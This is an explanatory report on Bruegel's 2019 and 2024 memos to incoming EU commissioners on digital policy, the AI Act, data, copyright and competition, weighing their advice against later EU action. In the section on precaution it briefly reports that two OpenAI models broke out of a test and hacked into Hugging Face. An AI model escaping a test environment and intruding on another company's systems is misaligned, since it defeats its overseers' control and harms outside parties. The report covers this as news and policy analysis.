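# Bruegel's memos to the new EU leadership on digital and AI policy, 2019 and 2024

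## What the memos are, and what the 2019 digital memo advised

Bruegel is an economic policy think tank in Brussels, founded in 2005 by two French economists, Jean Pisani-Ferry and Nicolas Véron. Every five years since 2009, it has published a book of memos to the incoming leaders of the European Union's institutions. Each memo is a chapter of advice, ten to fifteen pages long and usually addressed to one office-holder. The 2019 and 2024 books both include memos on digital policy, competition and research, fields that cover most of what the EU does about technology companies and artificial intelligence (AI).

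Most of the addressees are European commissioners. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, enforces some of them itself and runs spending programmes such as research funding. It has 27 members, one from each EU country. The president gives each of them a policy area, or portfolio, and a mission letter with instructions for the job. The European Parliament then questions the candidates in public hearings and can in effect turn one down. Bruegel publishes its book after the European elections and before the new Commission starts work, when nobody yet knows exactly who will hold which portfolio.

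### Who pays for Bruegel

Bruegel spends about €7.8 million a year, according to *Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum, 2026), a study for the French government's planning office. The study ranked Bruegel's funding as the most varied among the main Brussels think tanks. Bruegel's membership brochure (2025) says that 31 percent of its funding comes from governments, 30 percent from companies, and 9 percent from other institutions, many of them central banks. The rest is mostly research grants and contracts. Its members include 19 governments, among them the UK's, and 48 companies. As of May 2025, the companies included Amazon, Apple, Google, Huawei, MediaTek, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

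Every corporate member pays the same €50,000 a year, and no member of any kind provides more than 5 percent of the budget, according to Bruegel's *Transparency* page. On those figures, the eight technology companies together pay only about €400,000, or roughly a twentieth of the total. Members also elect the board, have a say in the research programme and attend closed-door events. In *Braver, greener, fairer*, the editors, Demertzis and Wolff (2019), thank Bruegel's members and outside stakeholders, without naming them, for acting as sounding boards while the authors tested their ideas. A company with a stake in EU digital law could therefore in principle have commented on the advice before any commissioner read it.

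There is no evidence that a company ever changed a recommendation this way. In Bruegel's *Review Task Force Report 2025* (2025), a committee that Bruegel's members appoint every three years judged the research independent, but wanted Bruegel to stay vigilant about its growing income from private sources. Google is probably the largest private donor to Brussels think tanks as a group, at around €1 million a year by Blum's cautious estimate.

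### How the books come about, and who received them

For the 2019 book, the editors put out a call for ideas about a year ahead, and 21 scholars wrote 16 memos. The 2024 book has 20 memos. Each memo in both books sets out the state of affairs, then the challenges, then recommendations. Bruegel takes no position. The views are those of each memo's authors, and Demertzis and Wolff admit that the contributors did not always agree. Demertzis, Sapir and Zettelmeyer (2024), the editors of the second book, *Unite, defend, grow*, also say the views are the contributors' own, but expect readers to find the memos broadly consistent. The advice on technology therefore has to be read portfolio by portfolio.

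Bruegel also had to guess what the portfolios would be. The 2019 digital memo is for a commissioner "responsible for digital services, content and networks", but no commissioner got exactly that job. Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, combined digital policy with industry, the single market, defence and space, and nominated Sylvie Goulard of France for the post. Parliament rejected her in October 2019, and Thierry Breton became commissioner instead. Margrethe Vestager ran competition policy and coordinated the digital work of other commissioners, including Breton.

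| Subject of the memo | In office from 2019 | In office from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital policy | Thierry Breton, with Margrethe Vestager coordinating | Henna Virkkunen |
| Competition | Margrethe Vestager | Teresa Ribera |
| Research and innovation | Mariya Gabriel | Ekaterina Zaharieva |

Virkkunen's full title includes "tech sovereignty, security and democracy". Tech sovereignty is the aim of reducing Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers of key technologies. No memo in the 2024 book has that title, because the book came out on 4 September and von der Leyen did not announce the title until 17 September.

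### Reception

Bruegel released two of the 2019 memos early, the one to the EU's three presidents in June and the one to the president of the European Central Bank in July. The rest followed with the book in September. The early release brought some attention, as the presidents' memo made the cover of a trade magazine, World Commerce Review's *EU ePub Summer 2019* (2019). Bruegel launched the 2024 book at its annual conference, with a podcast in which the editors again discussed the memo to the presidents. The news service Agence Europe covered the book twice. Its *Bruegel calls for efficiency to strengthen single market and boost competitiveness* (2024) highlighted the memo on the internal market, and its *Bruegel suggests creating European Energy Agency* dealt with energy, climate and the environment.

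The digital memos seem to have received less coverage. Scholars have rarely cited either book. The index EconPapers lists four works that cite Wolff and Demertzis, and none that cite the 2024 volume. Two of the four are papers from 2020, each with at least one author who also wrote for the book. Low citation counts are normal for this kind of writing and are weak evidence of whether a commissioner's staff read it. Bruegel's reviewers conceded in 2025 that its reach among policymakers is much harder to measure than its reach in the media.

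Maria Demertzis looked back at the first book in an opinion piece, Bruegel's *Braver, Greener, Fairer* (2024). She mainly argued that the five years had gone quite differently from what she and Wolff expected, because of the pandemic and then the war in Ukraine. She thought EU leaders had been braver than ever before, if only because the crises forced them to be. She mentioned digital policy once, as something the EU's recovery fund paid for, and claimed no credit for the memos.

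A memo has documented influence if an EU institution or official cites or credits it. If the EU did what a memo had advised, but there is no sign that the memo was the reason, that is later convergence. On the available evidence, everything the 2019 digital memo got right is later convergence.

### "Declare victory and move on"

J. Scott Marcus, then a senior fellow at Bruegel, wrote the 2019 digital memo. From 2014 to 2019, EU digital policy had centred on the digital single market, a programme to remove national barriers to online trade and digital services. It produced dozens of laws. Marcus had just co-written a study of their economic benefits for the European Parliament, and thought the EU had already secured most of the gains available from this approach. He therefore advised the new leadership to "declare victory and move on".

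Marcus wanted the new commissioner to move on to a much wider job. Digital technology had spread into every part of the economy, so the commissioner now needed to help business and government complete the change while keeping Europe competitive. Marcus saw that these responsibilities would reach far beyond the commissioner's authority, because colleagues in charge of finance, energy, transport or employment controlled most of the policy tools. Much of the memo therefore advises the commissioner to press others to act.

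The EU did move on in one sense, as its big digital laws of the next five years dealt with the power of large platforms, illegal content and AI, and not mainly with cross-border shopping. But the idea was not original to Marcus, who cites a 2018 paper from the Council, the body of national governments, calling for a "digitised Single Market" in place of a separate digital one. It also looks doubtful in hindsight that the advice succeeded, because the 2024 foreword by Demertzis and colleagues lists the digital economy among the areas where national red lines still hinder a deeper single market, with a large loss of efficiency.

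### The case for making the technology in Europe

The memo's argument about supply has aged best. Marcus concluded that Europe could no longer take its supplies of technologies such as AI for granted. Economists used to say that it hardly mattered whether European or American firms produced such technologies, because Europe could buy them and would gain more from using them across the whole economy than from making them. Marcus said this view was no longer convincing. The United States was tightening its rules on foreign investment, visas and exports in AI and robotics, partly because these technologies have military as well as civilian uses. China was the main target, but Marcus noted that the visa limits also applied to citizens of NATO allies.

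As remedies, he proposed that Europe buy from more countries or make more of the technology itself. Since it could not be self-sufficient in everything, it should concentrate on technologies that are especially critical, exposed to disruption, or hard to get elsewhere.

The test is sensible, but Marcus never really applied it. He gives a very broad list of candidates (AI, machine learning, big data, robotics, the internet of things, 5G and "key networks") and does not rank them. He leaves out computer chips, which pass his test more clearly than most of the items he lists. The EU later came to the same conclusion about chips and passed the European Chips Act in 2023.

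He was right about the underlying worry, and earlier than many. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries, including Poland. Europeans had little say in the rule or in the Trump administration's decision to withdraw it that May, before companies had to comply.

### Money for AI

The memo lists two key measures: public funding for AI and robotics, and private funding for young companies. Marcus bases the case for them on a comparison of private investment in AI in 2016, taken from a 2018 Commission paper.

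| Region | Private investment in AI, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Europe | €2.4–3.2 billion |
| Asia | €6.5–9.7 billion |
| North America | €12.1–18.6 billion |

North America was thus investing between four and eight times as much as Europe. The ranges are wide and the figures were already three years old, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

Marcus welcomed the Commission's proposal to spend €9.2 billion over seven years on a new programme, Digital Europe, and thought even more was likely to be necessary, though he gave no figure. Governments and Parliament approved less. Regulation 2021/694, which set up the programme, initially gave it €7.6 billion. About €2.1 billion of that was for AI, down from the €2.5 billion the Commission had requested.

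The cut may not have mattered much. Even the full €9.2 billion would have come to only €1.3 billion a year, and that had to cover supercomputers, cybersecurity and digital skills as well as AI. The gap with North America in private AI investment alone was at least €8.9 billion a year. The EU's pandemic recovery fund, which Marcus could not have foreseen, later provided far more money for digital projects. It required every country to devote at least a fifth of its plan to digital measures, but much of that money went to things like connections and online public services, and comparatively little to AI.

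So the second item on the list mattered most. Marcus blamed the weakness of European start-ups on a lack of venture capital, the difficulty of listing on a stock exchange, and insolvency laws that differ from country to country. The Capital Markets Union, the EU's long-running project to let savings and investment flow across borders, was supposed to fix these problems. Marcus thought it had made little progress and urged the digital commissioner to press colleagues on it. Five years later, Demertzis and colleagues reported only small steps. The EU simplified stock-market listings in 2024. The Commission had also proposed in 2022 to bring insolvency laws closer together, but the governments had not agreed to it by the end of the term.

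The memo had the same weakness that Marcus had seen in the job, because its most important recommendation was for somebody else. He partly admits this when he says that promoting the use of digital technology, especially in small firms, may be more feasible than promoting its production.

### Longer-lived phones

Phones are a minor topic in the memo but get its most detailed proposal. The digital commissioner would lead on only one environmental task, which was cutting the energy and materials that digital equipment consumes. Marcus pointed out that phones and tablets can work for four or five years, while most people replace theirs within two. He believed, without giving a source for the figure, that at least half of these replacements happen because the manufacturer stops supporting the software or because the battery dies and the owner cannot change it. The manufacturer may have good commercial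 reasons for sealing the battery, but does not pay for the resulting waste.

The EU already had a law for this kind of problem, the Ecodesign Directive, which lets the Commission set environmental standards for products. It had mostly covered machines that use a lot of electricity, such as clothes dryers, but not phones. Marcus thought a ban on short-lived devices too extreme. He suggested a label for devices with at least four years of manufacturer support and a battery that either lasts four years or can be replaced. A stronger version would tax devices that don't meet these criteria and use the money to subsidise those that do.

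Later EU rules closely match this advice, although the tax and the subsidy were not adopted. In June 2023 the Commission adopted ecodesign rules for phones and tablets, which have applied since June 2025. They call for operating system updates for at least five years after a model leaves the market. They also give manufacturers the same kind of choice on batteries that Marcus had described. Manufacturers can make the battery easy for the owner to replace, or they can make a device that resists dust and water and has a battery that keeps 80 percent of its capacity after 1,000 charges. A separate regulation added a label that covers battery life and ease of repair.

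Even so, this is convergence rather than influence, because the Commission could have taken the same advice from many others. Marcus cites a 2018 resolution of the European Parliament and a paper by two consumer organisations, both of which had already called for stronger action on phones.

### No law on AI

Marcus does not request anything in the memo like the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation of AI systems and general-purpose AI models. He mentions regulation of digital services and equipment among the instruments open to the commissioner, alongside softer ones such as standards and expert panels, but he does not connect it with AI. He comes closest when he remarks that countries might conceivably agree on rules for autonomous weapons.

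This is odd, because Marcus had a good argument for such a law. He describes how American companies first opposed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, and then came to hope that other countries would copy it, since they had already paid the cost of complying and preferred one strict set of rules to dozens. He concludes that Europe's buying power lets it influence policy abroad and sometimes lead. Supporters of the AI Act would later make much the same argument about AI, but Marcus applied it only to privacy.

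Timing explains some of this. On 16 July 2019, von der Leyen promised legislation on AI within her first 100 days. The most recent source in Marcus's notes dates from 1 July, so he had probably finished the memo before her promise. But timing does not explain why the memo doesn't mention the ethics guidelines for AI that a group of experts appointed by the Commission had published that April.

By the end of September Bruegel had taken up the subject in *Questions to Sylvie Goulard, Commissioner designate for Internal Market* (2019), a list of questions published ahead of her hearing. The post draws on the digital memo for its account of the main challenges. It criticises Goulard's mission letter for burying the large strategic issues under small tasks, and for leaving unclear whether she was to lead the work on technological sovereignty or only contribute to it. It also asks which aspects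 of AI were ripe for public intervention and where intervention would be premature, and suggests liability rules for machine learning as a possibility. These are good questions, and none of them is in the memo. Because Bruegel was citing its own work, the post is not evidence that the memo influenced the EU. Within two weeks Goulard was no longer a candidate.

Breton took over responsibility for AI legislation. The Commission published a discussion paper in February 2020 but did not propose the AI Act until April 2021, missing the 100-day deadline. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a month before Bruegel's next book came out, and most of the work of applying it fell to Breton's successor.

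## The 2024 digital memo: the AI Act, data and copyright

Bertin Martens, a Bruegel fellow and former Commission economist, wrote Bruegel's *Memo to the commissioner responsible for digital affairs* (2024). The EU had just passed a series of digital laws, and Martens mainly advised the new commissioner to apply them in ways that would help European companies invest and innovate.

### The gap with the United States

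Martens reported that labour productivity in information and communication technology grew four times as fast in the US as in the EU between 2000 and 2021. He thought this was partly because the largest technology companies are American. They earn money worldwide, spend it on research and buy promising start-ups, including European ones. European firms produce good research but struggle to build large businesses on it because they lack venture capital and ways to reach customers. Martens did not think public money could make up the difference.

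Like Marcus five years earlier, he expected little further gain from removing national barriers to online trade, writing that the digital single market "may have run out of steam" as a source of productivity growth. Most remaining barriers, such as differing consumer protection rules, affect offline trade just as much.

The advice does not fit the diagnosis very well. The Data Act and the AI Act came after 2021, and the GDPR has applied only since 2018, so these laws cannot explain most of a gap that opened over two decades. They could still make it worse, which is reason enough to keep their costs down. But Martens suspected that weak private finance was a bigger obstacle than market barriers, and his recommendations do not include a way to get more of it.

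### Virkkunen's instructions

Virkkunen received her mission letter two weeks after the memo came out. *Not yet Trump-proof*, a January 2025 Bruegel paper by Grabbe and Zettelmeyer, compared the new commissioners' mission letters with Bruegel's memos. In its annex on digital policy, Martens wrote that the Commission was starting with the kind of hardware and network spending it had planned for decades, plus a new law to give small innovative firms more computing capacity. The Commission also planned to make EU data law simpler and more coherent, as he had advised.

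Martens doubted that subsidies for cloud hardware would do much unless someone could explain how the new data centres would become viable businesses. He now asked Virkkunen to work on capital for start-ups, which he had left open in the memo. He also backed a proposal to let innovative start-ups use a single EU-wide legal regime in place of 27 national ones. The proposal came from a report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission.

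Grabbe and Zettelmeyer point out that the mission letters often refer to Draghi's report, but they don't mention any references to Bruegel's memos. The later plan to simplify data law therefore agrees with the 2024 memo, but this is not treated as evidence that the memo influenced it.

### Steering the AI Act through guidelines

The Commission still had to write dozens of guidelines and implementing acts to settle how the AI Act would work in practice, and its new AI Office would draft them. Martens argued that the office could therefore still shift the balance between precaution and innovation without changing the law. He wanted it to keep the costs of compliance and market entry low and to avoid "excessively precautionary measures".

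Martens also wanted the guidelines to spell out the separate duties of a model's developer, the company that deploys it and the user. For example, a bank that builds an advice service on another company's model needs to know who is responsible for the service's mistakes. He thought the act dealt with stand-alone models, while the market was moving towards services that model developers and established firms build together. He was only partly right about the act, which has a chapter on general-purpose models but mostly regulates AI systems and their uses, such as screening job applicants.

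The Commission drew one of these lines in July 2025. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few companies will come near that threshold. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the act, came out the same month. Most major developers signed all of it, but Meta and xAI did not. In Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025), Martens judged that the chapters on transparency and safety would cost developers almost nothing extra.

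Guidelines can't postpone a legal deadline, however, and the biggest relief for companies required a new law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include analysing CVs and assessing loan applications, as Euronews (2025) reported. Parliament approved the change in June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July as Regulation 2026/1744, according to the law firm Cooley. This law, the AI omnibus, also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also added two bans, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes.

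| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products (originally August 2027) |

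By the time of the proposal, Martens had turned against guidelines. In Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025), he complained that they take years to write, that unrepresentative industry groups draft them, and that they end up as legal standards that lawmakers do not control. He now saw them as a source of uncertainty for investors. Some evidence supports him. The code of practice is itself a form of guidance, and in October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interpret a single commitment in it.

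In the memo, he called precautionary measures necessary and wanted the EU to pursue them vigorously alongside innovation. Fifteen months later, he wrote that the EU should abandon excessive precaution and give developers more room to experiment. He expected the AI omnibus to take at least a year to get through the political process, but it took eight months.

### The case for precaution

Martens's memo does not mention the act's strictest duties on model developers. These apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. Their providers must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act's preamble gives examples of the risks, including cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with making weapons. Martens writes only about "user safety", but most of the people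 harmed would not be users.

This gap also weakens his later argument. Martens claimed in December 2025 that the market punishes companies for bad AI models long before regulators can. That may be true when a chatbot gives its customers poor answers, but customers have little reason to punish a developer for harm to somebody else. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

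Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. 高 (2026) reported his remarks in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. His point is that regulators cannot judge a risk if they hear about it only when the company chooses to publish it, a problem that the duty to report serious incidents is meant to solve.

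The Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect a few weeks after the break-in. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said in September that developers should get their advanced models under control and that the EU could recall models in extreme cases.

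The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With so few staff, the regulator could easily do too little, although Martens worried about the opposite.

### Consent that software can read

Under the GDPR and the EU's rules on cookies, websites often need visitors' consent to collect data about them, which they request in pop-up notices. Martens did not think that clicking away these notices amounts to informed consent, and asking for it costs firms money. He proposed notices in a standard format that software can read. Each site would state what data it wants and why, and an AI assistant would compare this with the user's preferences and answer for them.

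In November 2025 the Commission proposed something similar in the Digital Omnibus, a companion to the AI omnibus that would amend EU privacy and data law. The proposal would have let users make their choice once, for instance in the browser, and required websites to respect it. Martens welcomed the idea but criticised an exemption for media sites, which he thought would distort the advertising market.

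National governments then deleted the browser rule in their negotiating position of 21 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. They would instead exempt six purposes, such as measuring a site's audience, from consent and make sites wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany and France had opposed the rule because they feared it would harm European businesses. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, attributed the deletion to intensive lobbying. The rule could still come back, as Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027.

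The governments kept another part of the Commission's plan, which would let companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" and people can object. Martens had called this overdue. He blamed national privacy authorities, which had interpreted the GDPR differently, for delaying several advanced models in the EU by nearly a year. But the governments refused to narrow the definition of personal data, a change that EU privacy regulators also opposed, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

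Some people dispute that privacy rules hold Europe back. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that good regulation is a condition of competitiveness, because people and companies invest where the rules are clear and protection is dependable. Martens cites research that found the GDPR had reduced digital investment and strengthened big technology companies at the expense of smaller ones. Both can be right, since a law can build trust and still be too burdensome. But pop-ups that nobody reads probably do little for trust, and Martens's proposal would have made them less burdensome while preserving the right to refuse.

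### Fewer data laws and more shared data

The EU has several laws that give people and firms access to data that others hold. They cover different kinds of data, from raw readings to processed results, and Martens asked why one or a few general laws would not be enough. The Digital Omnibus would repeal four of the smaller existing laws and move parts of them into the Data Act, which mainly covers data from connected devices such as cars and farm machines.

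Martens thought this tidying made sense but would change little, because the four laws hardly mattered and the Data Act had worse problems. Under that act, the owner of a machine can have its data sent to another firm, such as an independent repairer. But the manufacturer can charge for the transfer, and the recipient may not use the data to develop a competing product. In the memo, he had hoped the Commission could at least hold down the charges when it implemented the act. The national governments' October 2026 position instead gives more protection to trade secrets, which Rijo says was one of Germany's main demands.

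His other proposal was data pools, which combine data from many organisations. Martens expected voluntary sharing to fall short because a company decides whether to share its data based on its own gain, although the combined data may be worth far more to society. His model was the European Health Data Space, which requires hospitals and other holders of health data to make it available for research. Researchers apply to a public body for a permit and then analyse the data inside a secure computer system.

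Martens called these rules very well designed, but they were untested. The regulation entered into force only in March 2025, and most of its rules on research will not apply until March 2029. It makes participation compulsory, but the Commission's omnibus leaves participation in other data pools voluntary, and Martens doubts that firms will join. Plans for a farm data pool would let farmers set the price and terms of sharing. He objected that this contradicts the Data Act, which gives that control to the makers of farm machines, and wastes the wider value of the data.

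### Public platforms for payments and identity

Martens did not expect Europe to catch up with American platforms in markets they already dominate, so he looked for markets that were still open. He suggested a digital euro, central bank money for everyday electronic payments, and an EU-wide identity service that people could use to log in anywhere. Big platforms often began with one popular service and then added others for the same users. A public payment or login system could attract users in the same way, and many companies could build on it without any single firm controlling it.

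Both projects predated the memo. The Commission had proposed a law on the digital euro in June 2023. The EU's law on a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official documents and proves who the user is, had entered into force in May 2024. It obliges every EU government to offer a wallet by the end of 2026, and the largest online platforms must accept it as a login if the user wants. In October 2025 the European Central Bank said it could be ready to issue a digital euro in 2029, provided lawmakers passed the legislation during 2026.

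So the EU was already doing most of what Martens recommended here. His added idea, that these systems could grow into platforms for other services, remains untested. A government that offers an app can't make people use it often enough for businesses to build on it.

### Copyright and AI training

Developers train AI models on huge collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. Article 4 of Directive 2019/790, the EU's 2019 copyright law, lets companies copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them. Rights holders can opt out, for example with an instruction to web crawlers in a site's code. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs.

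Copyright gives creators exclusive rights as an incentive to create. Martens argued that generative AI had changed the balance, because it makes creative work cheaper to produce and also benefits the rest of the economy. He wanted the widest possible access to training data to preserve these benefits and competition among developers. He suggested that the EU revise the opt-out, or at least interpret it generously in the guidelines for the AI Act.

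He gave more of the reasoning in Bruegel's *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright* (2025). Developers can buy licences from a few large publishers, but finding and paying millions of small rights holders would cost more than the licences are worth. Start-ups can't afford any licences. He also claimed that training alone does rights holders no economic harm, as long as the model does not reproduce their work.

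In the same article Martens says that opt-outs already cover 25 to 30 percent of all online content, which is probably far too high. Elsewhere he cites the best-known study of the question, *Consent in Crisis* by Longpre and colleagues (2024). It found that websites' instructions to crawlers fully blocked about 28 percent of the most important and actively maintained sources in one large training dataset, but only about 5 percent of its text.

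Many creators have the opposite complaint, that opt-outs protect too little. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* reports that when the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal, only 10 percent did. Yet in a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95 percent wanted AI companies to ask permission first. This suggests that many people who object to training never opt out, because they don't know they can or because it is too much trouble. Opt-outs can also fail for technical reasons. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a group that compiles image datasets for AI, for ignoring an opt-out. According to SAA, a society of audiovisual authors, LAION replied that software could not read it. Kneschke lost in September 2024 because the court treated the dataset as scientific research.

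The claim that training does no harm is the weakest part of Martens's case. Some publishers already sell licences for AI training, so an unlimited right to train would cost them that income. Martens himself acknowledges that AI answers are reducing visits to publishers' websites. The line between training and copying is also less clear than his argument requires. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised German song lyrics and could reproduce them. A study for the European Parliament (2025) concluded that the exception for automated analysis fits AI training poorly, and called for fair pay, licensing and opt-outs that work the same way across the EU. Martens's point about transaction costs is stronger, since small rights holders would still face them.

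So far the EU has kept the opt-out but has not enforced it very strictly. Signatories of the code of practice promise to respect opt-outs. A separate template tells developers to list only the most important websites they took data from, so they need not track down every small publisher. Martens described this as a subtle weakening of enforcement and thought it had helped persuade most big developers to sign. This is close to the generous reading he had asked for, though again nothing shows that the memo was the reason. To make opt-outs work better, the Commission has also asked developers and rights holders which technical standards can be reliably detected by software, with answers due by 23 January 2026, according to the law firm CMS.

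Martens still preferred a change in the law. In September 2025 he proposed to treat training data rather like patents, where anybody may read and learn from an invention but only the owner may sell it. AI models could then learn from anything they can lawfully access, and the law would restrict only what they produce. But he was wary of asking for this soon. A draft report in the European Parliament proposed that AI models cover the whole press, which he thought would amount to compulsory fees to every press publisher, so reopening the directive could leave developers worse off.

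## The competition memos: from caution in 2019 to enforcement in 2024

The competition commissioner depends less on colleagues than the digital commissioner does. The Commission can itself fine companies that form cartels or abuse a dominant position, and it can block mergers. Governments also need its approval to give firms support, known as state aid, that could distort competition. Bruegel's two competition memos therefore addressed a commissioner who could carry out much of the advice without a new law.

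### Heim's defence of the existing rules

In February 2019 the Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom. The German and French governments replied with a manifesto asking for looser merger rules and a right for national governments to override the Commission in certain cases. Mathew Heim, who wrote that year's memo, wanted the commissioner to resist this kind of pressure. He thought protectionist rule changes would make European companies less competitive in the medium to long term. He also proposed a clear separation between making competition policy and deciding cases.

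Heim was open to some change. He wanted the Commission to accept short-term losses of competition more readily where long-term gains would outweigh them and were sufficiently guaranteed. He also asked for guidance on state-controlled foreign companies and for a task force to measure how much foreign governments distort European markets. The EU went further in 2022 with the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which lets the Commission investigate subsidised foreign companies that buy European firms or bid for public contracts.

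Heim was most cautious about digital platforms. Competition authorities usually define a market by asking whether customers would switch if the price rose slightly, a test that does not work for free services. Heim saw no need for a "revolution" in the basic concepts and suggested combining several measures of market power. He wanted the Commission to hire more software engineers, monitor important markets routinely and check afterwards whether its decisions had worked. He also warned the Commission against appearing to punish the most successful firms without clear evidence of harm to consumers.

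The Commission gradually updated its concepts, including its notice on how to define markets. But in December 2020 it also proposed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires very large platforms, called gatekeepers, to open their markets. Under the DMA, the Commission does not have to prove harm case by case. Heim had noticed that experts disagreed about whether platforms required new tools. He expected a consensus to form during the term, and it did, but it favoured a more drastic answer than anything in his memo.

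### Scott Morton's programme

Fiona Scott Morton, a Yale economist, wrote the 2024 memo. Margrethe Vestager had picked her in 2023 to be the Commission's chief competition economist, but Scott Morton withdrew after French politicians objected to giving the post to an American who had consulted for large technology companies. In the memo, she told the new commissioner to expect heavy lobbying from those companies and to "have backbone".

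Scott Morton wanted vigorous enforcement in markets that already work fairly well, and state aid that creates competition where markets are missing or broken. Where a monopoly already exists, she wanted regulation, above all through the DMA. She thought earlier competition cases against the platforms had failed because the companies accepted remedies and kept their market positions.

Her longer policy brief from the same month, *The three pillars of effective European Union competition policy* (2024), replies to a July speech in which von der Leyen asked for a competition policy "more supportive of companies scaling up in global markets". The president had therefore already announced a different direction when Bruegel published the memo.

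### Why merger control need not keep companies small

Scott Morton argues that the EU does not have to choose between competition and large companies. If two big European rivals want to merge and no foreign company sells the same product in Europe, the merger may well harm customers, so the Commission may block it. She thinks Europe would lose little from a blocked merger, because charging monopoly prices at home does not make a company better at winning customers abroad.

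If foreign companies already sell in Europe, customers have alternatives. The Commission then gives little weight to European market shares and will probably approve the merger. A merger can also be harmless if foreign companies are about to enter the European market, but Scott Morton wants good evidence of this, because merging companies have made the claim so often that regulators have stopped believing it.

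The Siemens–Alstom case depended partly on this last question, and the Commission saw little prospect of Chinese train makers entering Europe soon. Five years later China's state-owned CRRC bid for a Bulgarian train contract, but withdrew in March 2024 after the Commission opened an investigation under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation. The outcome supports Scott Morton's view that the EU should deal with subsidised rivals through that regulation and tariffs. But the bid also suggests that Siemens and Alstom had some basis for their concern about Chinese competition.

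Her argument is weakest where a producer must be very large relative to the European market to be efficient and no trade brings in competition. She concedes that Europe must then either accept smaller, costlier producers or allow a monopoly and regulate it.

The Commission approved more than 99 percent of the mergers it reviewed in the past ten years, and 95 percent without conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). These figures fit her claim that merger control rarely stops companies growing, but they exclude deals that companies never proposed because their lawyers expected a refusal.

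### Money in return for reform

Scott Morton would rather help companies grow by giving them a bigger market, and uses mobile networks as an example. Each EU country manages its own radio spectrum, the frequencies the networks use, so an operator in ten countries faces ten sets of rules and misses out on some economies of scale.

She would offer EU money to support a country's operators only if the country first aligned its spectrum rules with the others'. Ministers who want the money for their country's operators would have a reason to push the reform through. Operators could then grow by merging across borders, which does not reduce the number of networks available to customers in any one country. A national government, a regulator or an EU agency could design such a scheme, and the Commission's competition department would check that it increases competition.

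This is a clever use of money, because it targets the national governments that block so much of the single market. Scott Morton writes in the brief that such subsidies need not be large, but this seems optimistic for spectrum. Governments value control over their frequencies partly because they sell them, and Germany raised about €6.5 billion in its 2019 auction. A small subsidy would probably work better for her other example, common technical standards for charging electric cars, where governments have less to lose.

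### Tacit collusion and small acquisitions

Competitors can keep prices high without an agreement by watching one another and not undercutting. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is usually legal. Scott Morton wanted a new power to investigate such markets and disrupt the behaviour. It would also cover markets where companies exploit customers' habits, such as sticking with a default. The Commission had suggested a similar tool in 2020 and then dropped it. Draghi's report revived the idea a few days after Bruegel's book came out.

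She also worried that dominant companies could end competition from promising start-ups by buying them. These deals often escape review because the thresholds depend on turnover, and a start-up may have almost none. From 2021, the Commission got around this by inviting national authorities to refer such deals to it under Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation, even when they had no power to review the deals themselves. It used this method against the acquisition of Grail, a cancer-test developer, by Illumina, a US maker of gene-sequencing machines.

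On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept merger referrals under Article 22 from countries that lacked the power to review the deals themselves. The memo, published the next day, still lists Article 22 among the reforms that had filled a gap. That description was out of date, but Scott Morton's call for an "accepted and settled" way to review small deals still applied. The Commission can still review a deal if a country calls it in under its own powers and refers it, as Italy did with Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli software company Run:ai, which the Commission approved in December 2024. Its ability to review small deals this way depends on which countries have such powers and choose to use them.

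### The mission letter and the case for champions

Teresa Ribera's mission letter of September 2024 asked for a review of the merger guidelines so that they would give "adequate weight" to matters such as the investment needs of certain strategic sectors. It also asked for a new state aid framework to support renewable energy, cleaner industry and clean technology manufacturing.

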